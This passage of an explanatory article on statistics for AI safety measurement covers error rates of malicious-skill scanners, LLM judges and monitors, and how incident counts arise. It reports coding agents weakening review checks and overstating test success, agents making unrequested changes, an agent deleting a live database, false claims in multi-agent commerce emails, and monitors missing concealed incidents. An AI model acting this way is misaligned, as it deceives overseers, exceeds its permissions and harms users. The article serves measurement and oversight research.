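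The likely reason is how the skills qualified for the audit. The 276 skills are less than half a percent of the listings the three scanners covered, and all of them date from before 20 March and had not changed since. Age alone does not explain why so few qualified, because nearly half of June's listings already existed in March. The audit's figures imply that VirusTotal had flagged about 19% of the 276, two and a half times the share it flagged across the registry. *Context Matters* reports that, around March, VirusTotal had flagged 36.20% of the ClawHub skills for which it had results. Some unchanged skills may still have carried verdicts from that period.

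The audit is still a fair test of the scanners within the group of 276, and its weights correct for the unequal sampling. But the weights can't account for skills that had no chance of selection. An audit of the whole registry would have to sample from all current listings and save each skill's files at the time of the scan, so that reviewers would not depend on an old archive.

### The repository review

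In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer and colleagues instead asked whether a flagged skill still looks suspicious to someone who also sees the project it comes from. For example, a skill that probes networks may look alarming by itself but normal in a repository of security tools.

They began with skills that both the Cisco scanner and their GPT-5.3 judge had flagged, and that the scanner had rated high or critical in severity. This gave 8,153 pairs of a skill and a repository, since one skill can appear in several repositories. They excluded ClawHub skills, which have no GitHub repository to compare with, and skills stored at the top level of a repository. They drew 3,000 of the remaining pairs at random and could download the repositories for 2,887 of them.

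A language model then assessed whether each skill fitted the project's subject, code and documentation, and whether the repository itself seemed malicious. To limit costs, the model received at most 200 lines from the skill and the project's README, and 100 from each of three other files. Fifteen pairs (0.52%) remained suspicious.

The 0.52% is a share of the skills that two detectors had already flagged. Readers could easily mistake it for a share of all 238,180 skills in the collection, because the paper's abstract describes the collection just before giving the figure. That misreading would give about 1,240 suspicious skills, while 0.52% of the pairs that both detectors flagged is at most about 42. Neither number is an estimate of how many malicious skills exist, because Holzbauer and colleagues did not look for cases that one or both detectors had missed.

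The definition of "suspicious" was also narrow. The fifteen were cases where the skill matched the repository's code and the repository itself looked suspicious, so the count might miss a malicious skill that an attacker added to an otherwise ordinary project. Another 
measure in the paper combines how well a skill fits its repository with how established the repository is, and 121 pairs, or 4.2%, scored low on it. Many of those may be new or unpopular projects, but the review doesn't show that they are harmless.

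To validate the method, two researchers independently examined a random sample of 20 flagged repositories. Two were no longer available, and both researchers judged the other 18 benign. This suggests that most flags were false alarms, but 18 checks are too few to confirm a rate near 0.5%. Even if 15% of the flagged repositories were malicious, a sample of 18 would contain no malicious ones about 5% of the time. The two missing repositories add uncertainty, because their owners or GitHub may have removed them for being malicious. The sample also had only about a one in ten chance of including any of the fifteen suspicious cases, so it can't show whether those were malicious.

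### Errors in human labels

All these calculations assume that the reviewers' labels are correct. *MOTIF* reports that researchers consider the error rate of manual malware analysis negligible, but that is doubtful for agent skills, where the label often depends on what the skill's author intended.

In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) reviewed two sets of skills that earlier studies had labelled malicious. They called a skill malicious only if it was designed to compromise its user, and suspicious if its intent was unclear. They called a skill with a legitimate purpose risky if its behaviour could cause harm, and benign if they found no harmful behaviour.

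| Source of the skills | Labelled malicious before | Still malicious | Benign | Risky or suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' sandbox study | 157 | 95 | 34 | 28 |
| ClawHub skills in *MalSkillBench*, without duplicates | 193 | 148 | 19 | 26 |

Only 95 (61%) of the skills from the sandbox study kept their label in the second review. Counting just those would lower the study's rate from 0.16% to 0.10% of the skills it collected. Liu and colleagues had described their count as a lower bound, which is true only if their reviewers made no false positives. Some of the changes reflect a different definition, particularly for the 28 skills relabelled as risky or suspicious. The 34 relabelled as benign are harder to explain that way, because Liu and colleagues had also required harmful behaviour and signs of intent. The second review could also be wrong about some of them.

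Wrong labels also distort the measured accuracy of detectors. If Yang and colleagues are right, a perfect detector of malicious skills would flag 95 of the 157, and researchers who used the original labels would measure its sensitivity as 61%. Yang and colleagues didn't recheck every label in the artificial benchmarks they used. When they later studied the scanners' misses, they found at least six skills that the benchmarks had wrongly labelled malicious.

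#### What agreement between reviewers shows

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends using several human raters for subjective labels such as harmfulness, because raters often disagree and have biases. It advises researchers to measure agreement between raters and to randomise the order of any samples they label themselves. Low agreement suggests that the definition is unclear or that the samples don't contain enough evidence, while high agreement is less informative because raters can make the same mistake.

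Suppose 1% of skills are malicious, and two reviewers judge the same large random sample. Each catches 90% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The table compares reviewers whose false positives are independent with reviewers who wrongly flag exactly the same harmless skills, perhaps because their instructions describe a common practice as malicious.

| | Independent false positives | Same false positives |
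|---|---|---|
| Skills on which the reviewers agree | 97.9% | 99.8% |
| Cohen's κ | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Skills that both reviewers flag (true rate 1%) | 0.8% | 1.8% |

The second pair of reviewers agrees almost perfectly but gives a much worse estimate of the malicious share. The first pair agrees on 97.9% of skills mostly because nearly all skills are obviously harmless, so its κ is only moderate. Each reviewer in the first pair, working alone, would put the malicious share at 1.9%, almost twice the true rate. Human false positives therefore inflate a low rate just as a scanner's do.

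Reviewers can correct oversights by discussing their labels, but their agreement afterwards is not independent evidence, because one may have persuaded the other. Xiong and Zhang kept both reviewers' original labels but do not report how often the two agreed before their discussion. In Liu and colleagues' sandbox study, two reviewers agreed that all 157 skills were malicious, but Yang and colleagues rejected 62 of those labels.

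Reviewers can also miss malicious skills, which weakens the evidence from a sample in which they find none. If the reviewers in the running example recognise only 80% of malicious skills, their 200 checks provide about as much evidence as 160 perfect ones. The upper limit for missed cases then rises from about 140 to about 175. Researchers can estimate how often reviewers miss malicious skills by mixing known examples, unlabelled, into the sample. This estimate applies to the registry only if those examples are about as hard to recognise as the ones the scanner missed.

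## Scoring real conversations and agent sessions

Scans and manual reviews of skills measure what an agent could install, not what it does. They miss misbehaviour that involves no malicious skill, and they count malicious skills even if no one loads them. To count misbehaviour itself, researchers score records of real use, which are conversations for chatbots and sessions, also called trajectories, for coding agents. A session contains the user's instructions, the agent's messages, the commands it ran, their results and sometimes its reasoning. An LLM judge usually does the scoring.

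### Misbehaviour in coding sessions

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the AI research organisation Transluce looked for two kinds of misbehaviour in about 8,600 coding sessions. In the first, the agent weakens the review of its own work without the user's permission, for instance by skipping a required check. In the second, it overstates its success, for instance by reporting test results it never obtained.

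The judge, Anthropic's Opus 5, followed a written rubric for each behaviour. It first decided whether the behaviour was present and then whether it was severe. A case was severe if the conduct was flagrant or if it had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live. If the record didn't settle whether a case was severe, the judge had to mark it as not severe.

Some of the sessions came from Transluce's own staff. The rest came from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of sessions by open-source developers.

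| Severe cases | *SWE-chat* sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening review | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overstating success | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

Transluce's summary gives a rate of "around 2%" for each behaviour in 8,600 sessions, but that is the rate for *SWE-chat* only. Across both sources, each behaviour's rate is about 1.1%. This combined rate depends on how many sessions Transluce happened to take from each source, so it is no more meaningful than the *SWE-chat* rate.

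The judge flagged about 95 of the 4,990 sessions (1.9%) as severe cases of weakened review. If its specificity were 99%, about 50 of those flags, or roughly half, would be false. The next table applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to the 1.9% rate for several possible error rates.

| Specificity | False flags | Corrected rate if sensitivity is 90% | Corrected rate if sensitivity is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
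| 99.0% | About 50 | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| 99.5% | About 25 | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| 99.9% | About 5 | 2.0% | 3.6% |

Transluce compared the judge with a small set of hand-labelled sessions but gives no error rates, so we can't tell which row applies. In Transluce's own 3,671 sessions, the judge flagged 0.0% as severe cases of weakened review, which means at most one session. Its false positive rate there was therefore very probably below 0.13%. If the rate is similar in the *SWE-chat* sessions, the judge would produce only about six false flags in them.

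That reassurance is limited because, as Transluce points out, many sessions have no review requirement. An agent can't weaken a check that doesn't exist, so the judge can easily clear these sessions. If only 5% of Transluce's own sessions had a relevant check, about 180 were difficult to judge, and the judge's false positive rate on such sessions could be as high as 2.6%.

#### Rechecking only the severe flags

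Transluce worked hardest to avoid false positives among severe cases. Its researchers ran the rubrics on 100 random sessions, spot-checked the severe flags, and then rewrote the rubrics. For each severe flag, they had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, make the best case that the behaviour was absent and decide whether to overturn the judge's decision. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubrics again.

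The second model never looked at sessions that the judge had passed. This is a version of the verification bias described in the previous section. The recheck can't recover missed cases, and it may also overturn some correct flags. As an example, take a judge with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and a sceptic that overturns 80% of the false flags and 10% of the true ones. In 4,990 sessions with 100 severe cases:

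| | True flags | False flags | Reported rate (true rate 2.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 80 | 49 | 2.6% |
| After the recheck | 72 | 10 | 1.6% |

The recheck makes each flag much more trustworthy, with precision rising from 62% to 88%. But it also turns an overestimate into an underestimate.

The 100 random sessions were too few to show how many severe cases the judge missed. At a rate of 1.9%, they would contain about two severe cases, with a 15% chance of containing none. Transluce also found that some kinds of misbehaviour are harder to detect than others. Noticing that an agent left something out requires checking the whole session, whereas a false statement can often be compared with a single result, so the judge's sensitivity is probably lower for omissions.

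### When one user supplies half the cases

Almost half of the severe cases of weakened review came from one *SWE-chat* user. Transluce suggests that this user's sessions contained unusually explicit rules about code review, which gave the agents more rules to break and the judge a clear standard to apply.

This makes the 1.9% much less certain than it would be with 4,990 independent sessions, which would give a 95% interval of about 1.5% to 2.3%. Sessions by one user aren't independent, because they share the same project, instructions and habits. Whether this user is in the dataset also affects the rate more than any other source of sampling variation.

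A cluster bootstrap takes this into account. Researchers resample whole users, with all their sessions, instead of single sessions. In some of these resamples the heavy user is absent, and in others that user appears two or three times. If the user contributed 45 of the 95 severe cases and 200 of the 4,990 sessions (an invented number), the results would look roughly like this:

| Times the heavy user is drawn | Share of resamples | Severe rate |
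|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 1.0% |
| Once | 37% | 1.9% |
| Twice | 18% | 2.7% |
| Three times or more | 8% | 3.4% or more |

A realistic interval would therefore run from about 1% to more than 3%, even before allowing for the judge's errors or variation among the other users.

The effect is large in practice. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026), AI agents ran competing vending businesses in 20 one-year simulations. An LLM judge and automatic fact checks classified 12.6% of the agents' 2,583 emails as misaligned, mostly because of false factual claims. Resampling whole simulations gave a 95% interval of 8.9% to 16.6%. Treating the emails as independent would have given an interval of 11.3% to 13.9%, a third as wide. The 2,583 emails gave only about as much precision as 280 independent emails would have.

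The estimated rates were 11.5% and 10.4% with two judges from other model families, so replacing the judge changed the result less than drawing another 20 simulations might have.

In the same data, the rate of misalignment depends heavily on the unit counted. Only 12.6% of emails were misaligned, but 74.7% of agents sent at least one during a simulation, and every simulation contained some. Agents sent about 33 emails each on average. If every agent had sent that many, and each email had the same independent chance of being misaligned, nearly 99% of agents would have sent at least one misaligned email. The observed figure is lower because misaligned emails were clustered and some agents sent more emails than others, as with flagged skills in repositories.

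Clustering by user also makes the choice of denominator important. If a fifth of *SWE-chat* sessions had a review rule that the agent could break, a rate of 1.9% across all sessions would be 9.5% among those with a rule. A company that introduces strict review rules could see its rate per session rise even if its agents became more obedient. Researchers could avoid this problem by reporting how many sessions had an applicable rule and in how many of them the agent broke it.

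### Precision without sensitivity

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues at Meta, 2026) found misbehaviour in about 29% of coding sessions, roughly fifteen times the rates of severe misbehaviour that Transluce found. Most of the gap comes from the definition, because *Wink* counted ordinary failures that waste a developer's time, whether or not they were serious.

| Misbehaviour | Share of sessions |
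|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 15.95% |
| Repeated failures in using tools | 14.02% |
| Made changes nobody requested | 6.62% |
| Got stuck in a loop | 5.21% |
| Any of these | 29.2% |

The sample was 42,920 sessions drawn at random from five weeks of use by Meta's developers. Nanda and colleagues built a separate LLM classifier for each category. They required each classifier to have a precision of at least 80% because they planned to base automatic fixes on the results.

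At 80% precision, the share of sessions correctly flagged in at least one of the four categories could be less than 80% of the share flagged. The classifiers raised 17,893 flags on 12,499 sessions, or 29.2% of the sample, because some sessions were flagged for more than one problem. Up to 3,579 of those flags could be false. In the worst case, each false flag would be the only one on its session, which would leave 8,920 sessions with real misbehaviour, or 20.8% of the sample. Taking 80% of 29.2% would give 23.4%, which is too high for a lower bound.

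Neither figure includes misbehaviour that the classifiers missed. The number of true cases equals the number of correct flags divided by the sensitivity, so:

True prevalence = flagged share × precision / sensitivity

For a flagged share of 29.2% and a precision of 80%, the result depends heavily on the sensitivity.

| Sensitivity | True prevalence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 26% |
| 80% | 29% |
| 50% | 47% |
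| 30% | 78% |

The flagged share equals the true prevalence only when precision and sensitivity are equal, because false flags and missed cases then cancel out. Raising precision usually lowers sensitivity, since a cautious classifier leaves doubtful cases unflagged. Caution makes sense for a system that interrupts an agent at work, but it makes the flagged share a poor estimate of prevalence.

The 80% precision also has to hold for the sessions being counted. Nanda and colleagues developed their categories from sessions that users had disliked, and they took examples for the classifiers from user complaints. Misbehaviour is more common in such sessions than in ordinary ones, and precision falls as misbehaviour becomes rarer. A classifier with 70% sensitivity and a 17.5% false positive rate would have 80% precision if half the sessions contained misbehaviour. If 20% did, its precision would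 be 50%, and it would flag 28% of sessions. A flagged share close to the one at Meta could therefore come from a true rate of 20%, if researchers measured the precision on a sample with too many problem sessions.

Comparisons between models need similar care. Sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 had fewer failures to follow instructions than those with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.19% against 18.69%) but more loops (3.59% against 2.18%). These differences are too large to be chance, but they could still come from the classifiers, if one model describes its mistakes more openly than the other, or from developers giving the two models different tasks. Transluce warns against comparing models in its own data because their tasks may differ.

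### When a detector finds nothing

A measured rate of zero can mean that no misbehaviour occurred or that the detector missed it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a detector that missed defects in an agent that takes food and drink orders for brands in South-East Asia. In one batch of 100 test conversations, an automatic pass-or-fail check passed them all, but human review of the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as mistakes about the contents of the cart.

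The main cause was that the gate never used the quality scores an LLM judge gave every conversation. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate passed all 220.

In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the same gate had reported 121 failures, or 32%. In all 121, the agent had returned no response. The gate's failure rate fell from 32% to zero, which someone might have read as an improvement in the agent's answers, although neither number measured their quality.

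The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't help when the detector flags nothing, because the corrected estimate is then zero if specificity is perfect and negative otherwise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that someone who sees only a 0% rate can't put any limit on the true rate without human data.

#### An upper limit that includes sensitivity

Human data on sensitivity would make such a limit possible. The rule of three from the previous section puts the upper 95% limit at 3/n when n checks find nothing, assuming that each check would recognise a case. If the detector recognises only a share Se of cases, a randomly chosen item is a detected case with probability π × Se. The rule then limits that product to 3/n, which gives:

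Upper limit for π ≈ 3 / (n × Se)

If a detector finds no failures in 100 conversations, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3% at perfect sensitivity, 15% at 20% sensitivity, and 60% at 5% sensitivity. At sensitivities below 3%, the calculated limit exceeds 100%, so the result doesn't constrain the failure rate.

The first of these limits would be misleading for the ordering agent, judging by human labels. Two annotators independently labelled another 80 of its test conversations without seeing the judge's results. One found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in nine (11%). Both found defects in the same eight conversations, and most of their disagreements were real defects that one had missed.

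The title *Catching One in Five* refers to the gate's estimated sensitivity. In the first batch, the gate caught two of nine recurring problems, or 22%, with an interval of 6% to 55%. Pooling several batches gave about 18%. Zhang and colleagues use these figures to correct a hypothetical reported rate. If such a gate reported defects in 10% of conversations, the corrected rate would be between 29% and 56%, for specificities from 95% to 100%.

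They call this an illustration. They did not measure specificity, and their sensitivity figure is a share of recurring problems, whereas the correction needs a share of individual turns or conversations. A program generated the test conversations and favoured difficult situations, where the gate is weakest, so the undercount should be smaller in real traffic. The 23 defects also rest mainly on one analyst's review.

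Their conclusion that any nonzero rate from an insensitive gate is an undercount is still too strong. If the specificity were 90%, false positives alone could account for a reported rate of 10%, and the corrected rate would be zero. Without the specificity, nobody can tell whether the reported rate is too low or too high.

#### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI monitors the coding agents its staff use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model reviews each session, including the agent's reasoning, after it ends and sends suspicious cases to people. Over five months, the model reviewed tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level.

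If there were 20 million sessions, the moderate alerts amount to 0.005%. Even if every alert was false, the monitor's false positive rate for such alerts can't be much higher than that, so false positives can't inflate the estimate by much in absolute terms. At a specificity of 99%, they could add up to one percentage point. Many of the alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke bad behaviour, so the rate in ordinary work was lower. The main uncertainty is how much the monitor missed.

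That uncertainty matters most for the zero. The next table gives the upper limit on the rate of top-level incidents in 20 million sessions.

| Sensitivity to top-level incidents | Upper limit per million sessions | Incidents expected at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.15 | 3 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 6 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 30 |
| 1% | 15 | 300 |

The last column equals 3 divided by the sensitivity, whatever the number of sessions. Monitoring more traffic therefore lowers the upper limit on the rate, but not on the number of incidents that could have gone unnoticed. If one incident could do great harm, the number may matter more than the rate.

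The sensitivity in this formula covers the whole process, including human review. A serious incident counts as missed if the monitor grades it as moderate and no reviewer raises the grade, or if a reviewer wrongly dismisses it. The monitor might also detect moderate incidents well but the most serious ones poorly, especially if those involve concealment.

IT Brief UK reports that the monitor also flagged every incident that staff had reported themselves. This is encouraging, but it does not measure sensitivity, because staff report only what they notice. For example, if a monitor catches all of 200 conspicuous incidents but only a quarter of 800 subtle ones, its sensitivity is 40%. If staff report 20 incidents and all of them are conspicuous, the monitor will still have flagged all 20. Comparing the two lists can't reveal incidents that both staff and the monitor missed.

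A small number of reports also leaves the sensitivity uncertain. Even if staff reports were a random sample of all incidents, a detector that caught ten out of ten would have a lower 95% limit of 74% on its sensitivity.

Red-teaming could provide a better estimate, because the testers know how many incidents they staged. If they staged 500 and the monitor flagged 400, its sensitivity to those incidents would be 80%. This estimate would apply to real incidents only if they were about as hard to detect as the staged ones. That is uncertain, particularly if the testers and the monitor's developers had the same kinds of misbehaviour in mind.

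### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

Harm in chatbot conversations is often rarer than the coding failures above and depends more on who the user is. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of conversation.

| Possible signs of | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
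| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These figures describe the state of the users, not misbehaviour by the model. OpenAI says an update reduced the share of undesired responses in such conversations by 65% to 80%, but it doesn't give the share for real traffic. In OpenAI's tests, the updated model met the company's standards in 91% to 97% of cases, but the test conversations were deliberately difficult, and OpenAI cautions that the error rates don't represent average use. Readers therefore can't calculate how often ChatGPT responds badly to a user in crisis.

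The two columns differ because a user sends many messages in a week, and one flagged message can be enough to put that user in the first column. For psychosis or mania, the user rate is seven times the message rate, so affected users send, on average, about one flagged message for every seven messages of any kind that an average user sends. The same calculation doesn't work for the suicide figures, because the user rate includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message rate also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

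False positives can inflate the share of users flagged much more than the share of messages flagged, because true flags tend to fall on the same few people while false ones are scattered across many. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one message in 100,000. If it flags 0.01% of messages in total, only a tenth of those flags are false. But if users send 50 messages a week on average and one flag is enough to count a user, about 0.05% of users will have a false flag in a given week. If 0.07% of users are flagged that week, most of them would have a false flag.

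OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases, and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. In the announcement, it doesn't report the detectors' sensitivity or specificity, or whether it corrected the rates for their errors. With 800 million weekly users, a rate of 0.07% is about 560,000 people. A change of 0.01 percentage points in the share of users falsely flagged would raise or lower that count by 80,000.

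Experts don't always agree on the labels either. Clinicians who rated whether the model's responses in such conversations were desirable agreed 71% to 77% of the time. A detector of bad responses trained or tested on such ratings would inherit that uncertainty.

A weekly rate also can't be converted into a yearly one. The yearly share would be 0.07% if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, and about 3.6% if they were different people each week. OpenAI would have to follow users over time to find out the yearly share.

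### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, measured something closer to misbehaviour by the model. It looked for conversations that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs, replacing their moral judgment or making important personal decisions for them. A chatbot could distort a user's beliefs by confirming a delusion, for example.

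The researchers sampled 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each scale. To protect users' privacy, the researchers saw only summaries of groups of conversations.

Severe potential for distorting a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. These figures measure potential because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values, such as regret over a message that Claude had written,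 appeared in 0.018%.

With 1.5 million conversations, sampling error is tiny. The 95% interval for the 0.076% rate runs from about 0.072% to 0.080%. Classifier error could be many times larger, and the validation was far too small to rule that out. One person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, which gave 350 labels. Opus 4.5 matched 74% of these labels exactly and came within one level on 96%.

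Those figures are good evidence that the model applied the scales as intended, but they don't measure its specificity. Even if it had wrongly rated none of the 50 conversations as severe, its false positive rate could be as high as 6%, about 80 times the published rate of 0.076%. To show that the false positive rate is below the published rate, the researchers would need nearly 4,000 labelled conversations with no false positives, and more if there were any.

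Rating errors of a single level can also distort prevalence estimates. Sharma and colleagues grouped 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorting beliefs. If these are all the cases in the sample, about 1,100 were severe and 6,100 moderate. If a tenth of the moderate conversations were wrongly rated severe, those errors would account for more than half of the severe count.

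The validation set also came from a different population. It contained English conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, and the researchers deliberately included many severe ones. As with benchmarks of malicious skills, the results provide little evidence about false alarms in ordinary conversations.

The first-stage screening model dropped 11.7% of conversations with at least one moderate or severe rating. If it missed severe belief distortion at the same rate, correcting for this alone would raise the estimate from 0.076% to 0.086%. The researchers describe their rates of actual disempowerment as probable lower bounds, since users may never return to a conversation to express regret. That is plausible, but the rates are lower bounds only if there are also few false positives, and the researchers checked these classifiers on only a handful of positive examples. They acknowledge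 that their method does not provide high-precision estimates.

#### From conversations to users

Privacy rules kept the researchers from linking conversations by the same person, so the study has no rate per user. If everyone had ten conversations in the week, the share of users with at least one severe conversation could be anywhere from 0.076% (if a few people had only severe ones) to 0.76% (if no one had more than one). So even if the two companies used the same definitions, OpenAI's 0.15% of users and Anthropic's 0.076% of conversations wouldn't show which chatbot has more troubled conversations.

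Counting conversations can also understate how much of the chatbot's use is affected, because a single question about cooking counts as much as a conversation that lasts for days. Many of the severe conversations the researchers describe ran to dozens or hundreds of exchanges. If severe conversations were ten times as long as average ones, 0.76% of all messages would belong to a severe conversation.

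### Who is missing from each sample

None of these studies sampled the use of AI in general. Each covers the records that one organisation held or could collect.

| Sample | Unit | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| *SWE-chat* | Session | Developers who don't publish their sessions, including most who work on private code |
| Transluce's own sessions | Session | Everyone outside Transluce |
| Nanda and colleagues | Session | Developers outside Meta, and Meta's developers when they use other tools |
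| OpenAI's internal monitoring | Session | Customers, and the few internal setups that the monitor doesn't cover |
| Zhang and colleagues | Generated conversation | Real customers |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT estimates | Message, weekly user | People who didn't use ChatGPT that week, including any who had given it up |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversation | Business and developer use of Claude, other chatbots, other weeks, and users with malicious intent |

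Sometimes the direction of the resulting error is fairly clear. Staff at an AI company probably notice and stop misbehaving agents sooner than most customers would, so serious consequences may be rarer in internal sessions. But staff also give agents harder tasks and more access. Developers who publish their sessions may remove embarrassing ones first, which would lower the rate in *SWE-chat*. Sharma and colleagues deliberately excluded users with malicious intent because they did not think a model should empower someone to do harm, but a study of dangerous assistance would need those conversations.

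The mix of topics can matter more than any of this. In the Claude data, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of all conversations. A companion chatbot where half of the conversations were about relationships would have a rate of at least 4%, even if its model behaved exactly as Claude did on every topic. To apply the result to another service, researchers should therefore weight each topic's rate by that topic's share of the service's conversations. This works only if users who discuss the same topic on the two services are similar.

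## Incident databases and agent cohorts

An AI company that searches its own session records knows how many sessions it searched. Most other people learn about misbehaving agents from news stories, court filings and researchers' disclosures. Incident databases collect these reports, but a list of incidents doesn't show how many sessions, tasks or users could have produced an incident.

Without that denominator, nobody can calculate incidence, the number of new events per unit of exposure. Prevalence is the share of a population affected at one moment. If developers upload 2,000 skills to a registry in June and 50 are malicious, the incidence is 25 per 1,000 uploads, whatever share of the registry was already malicious. Incidence usually suits agents' actions better, because actions such as deleting a file are events rather than lasting conditions.

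The number of recorded incidents can rise while the incidence falls. Suppose a database records 50 accidental deletions one year and 100 the next, while the number of agent sessions grows from one million to four million. If the database recorded every deletion in both years, the incidence has halved, from 50 to 25 per million sessions.

### What the Agent Incident Registry counts

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and September 2026. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, security advisories, academic papers, press reports and legal records. They found 602 candidates, which fell to 487 after they merged 115 duplicates. Each record must have a source that the researchers could retrieve and a supporting quotation from it. They excluded another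 52 leads from the statistics because they could not retrieve a source.

A record can cover a single victim or a whole campaign. One record describes a coding agent on the platform Replit that reportedly deleted a company's live database in July 2025. A malware campaign also gets one record, however many files it involved or people it harmed, so the 335 malicious skills that Koi traced to one campaign would count as a single record, just as the deleted database does.

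Many records describe no harm at all, because the registry includes vulnerabilities that researchers found before anyone exploited them.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Disclosure of a vulnerability to the vendor or public | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
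| All | 487 | 184 (38%) |

The 38% depends on how many records of each kind the registry holds. If researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations, the figure would fall to 31% even if no agent had become safer. A single publisher can also change such figures. In the 336 records where a generative AI system itself acted, the share with real harm is 24%, but it rises to 31% without the records from one security research website.

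Comparisons within the registry are just as unreliable. In those 336 records, real harm occurred in 8% of cases involving assistants and 54% of cases involving fully autonomous systems. The gap arises largely because 76 of the 83 assistant records are disclosures or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 records for autonomous systems. Among the remaining records, the shares involving real harm are similar, at 6 of 7 for assistants and 30 of 33 for autonomous systems.

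Kumar and colleagues state that none of their counts estimates incidence or prevalence. They don't know how many agents were running, and the counts depend on who publishes. For example, safeguards that work rarely make the news. Kumar and colleagues instead use the registry to find gaps in safety tests. All 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a benchmark for agent security, involve an attacker, but 92 of the registry's records describe failures without one.

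### Why incident counts rise

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three reasons why a count might rise: people use AI more, each use becomes more harmful, or a larger share of the harm gets reported. In simplified form:

Recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded

If AI use triples, harm per use halves, and growing media attention doubles the share of harms that get recorded, the number of recorded harms triples. A reader who saw only that number might conclude that AI had become more dangerous, even though harm per use had halved.

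Databases probably record only a small share of AI harms, because someone must notice the harm, attribute it to AI, keep a record and report it. A database must then find the report and judge it to be within scope. If 60% of the harms that reached each of these six steps passed it, fewer than 5% would be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues expect sudden, dramatic harm to vocal English-speaking victims to pass most easily, and slow or diffuse harm to go unrecorded. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies.

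The number of incidents recorded also depends on a database's methods. The AI Incident Database, whose contributors submit reports for editors to review, held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues wrote their paper. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it relies on a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Because the monitor works in four-day windows, later articles about an old incident can create a new entry.

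#### The self-harm case study

The framework separates the causes of a rising count by estimating harm and exposure for two periods and comparing their growth. If exposure rises while harm per exposure falls, the trend is "mitigating". If both rise, it is "escalating". Two other categories cover falling exposure, and a case is "unclassifiable" if the evidence is too weak.

Mengesha and colleagues applied this to conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

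| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Distinct individual cases in those OECD entries | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

The researchers removed duplicates and general stories about chatbots and mental health from the OECD monitor's 77 entries for 2025, which left three cases. Neither database could have revealed the millions of conversations in the lower rows, because most of them never become news.

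The researchers classified the trend as mitigating, with medium confidence. Their simulation gave this category a probability of 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating. The number of harmful conversations still rose by about two thirds because exposure tripled.

The fall in the harm rate comes almost entirely from one source, an estimate of harmful chatbot conversations about suicide. The researchers estimated the number of relevant conversations from chatbot usage and OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. They then multiplied that number by the share of undesired responses in OpenAI's own tests, which they put at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. If they had overestimated every month's conversations twofold, the estimate of harmful conversations would also have doubled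 and the rate would be unchanged. But their simulation treats errors in harm and exposure as independent.

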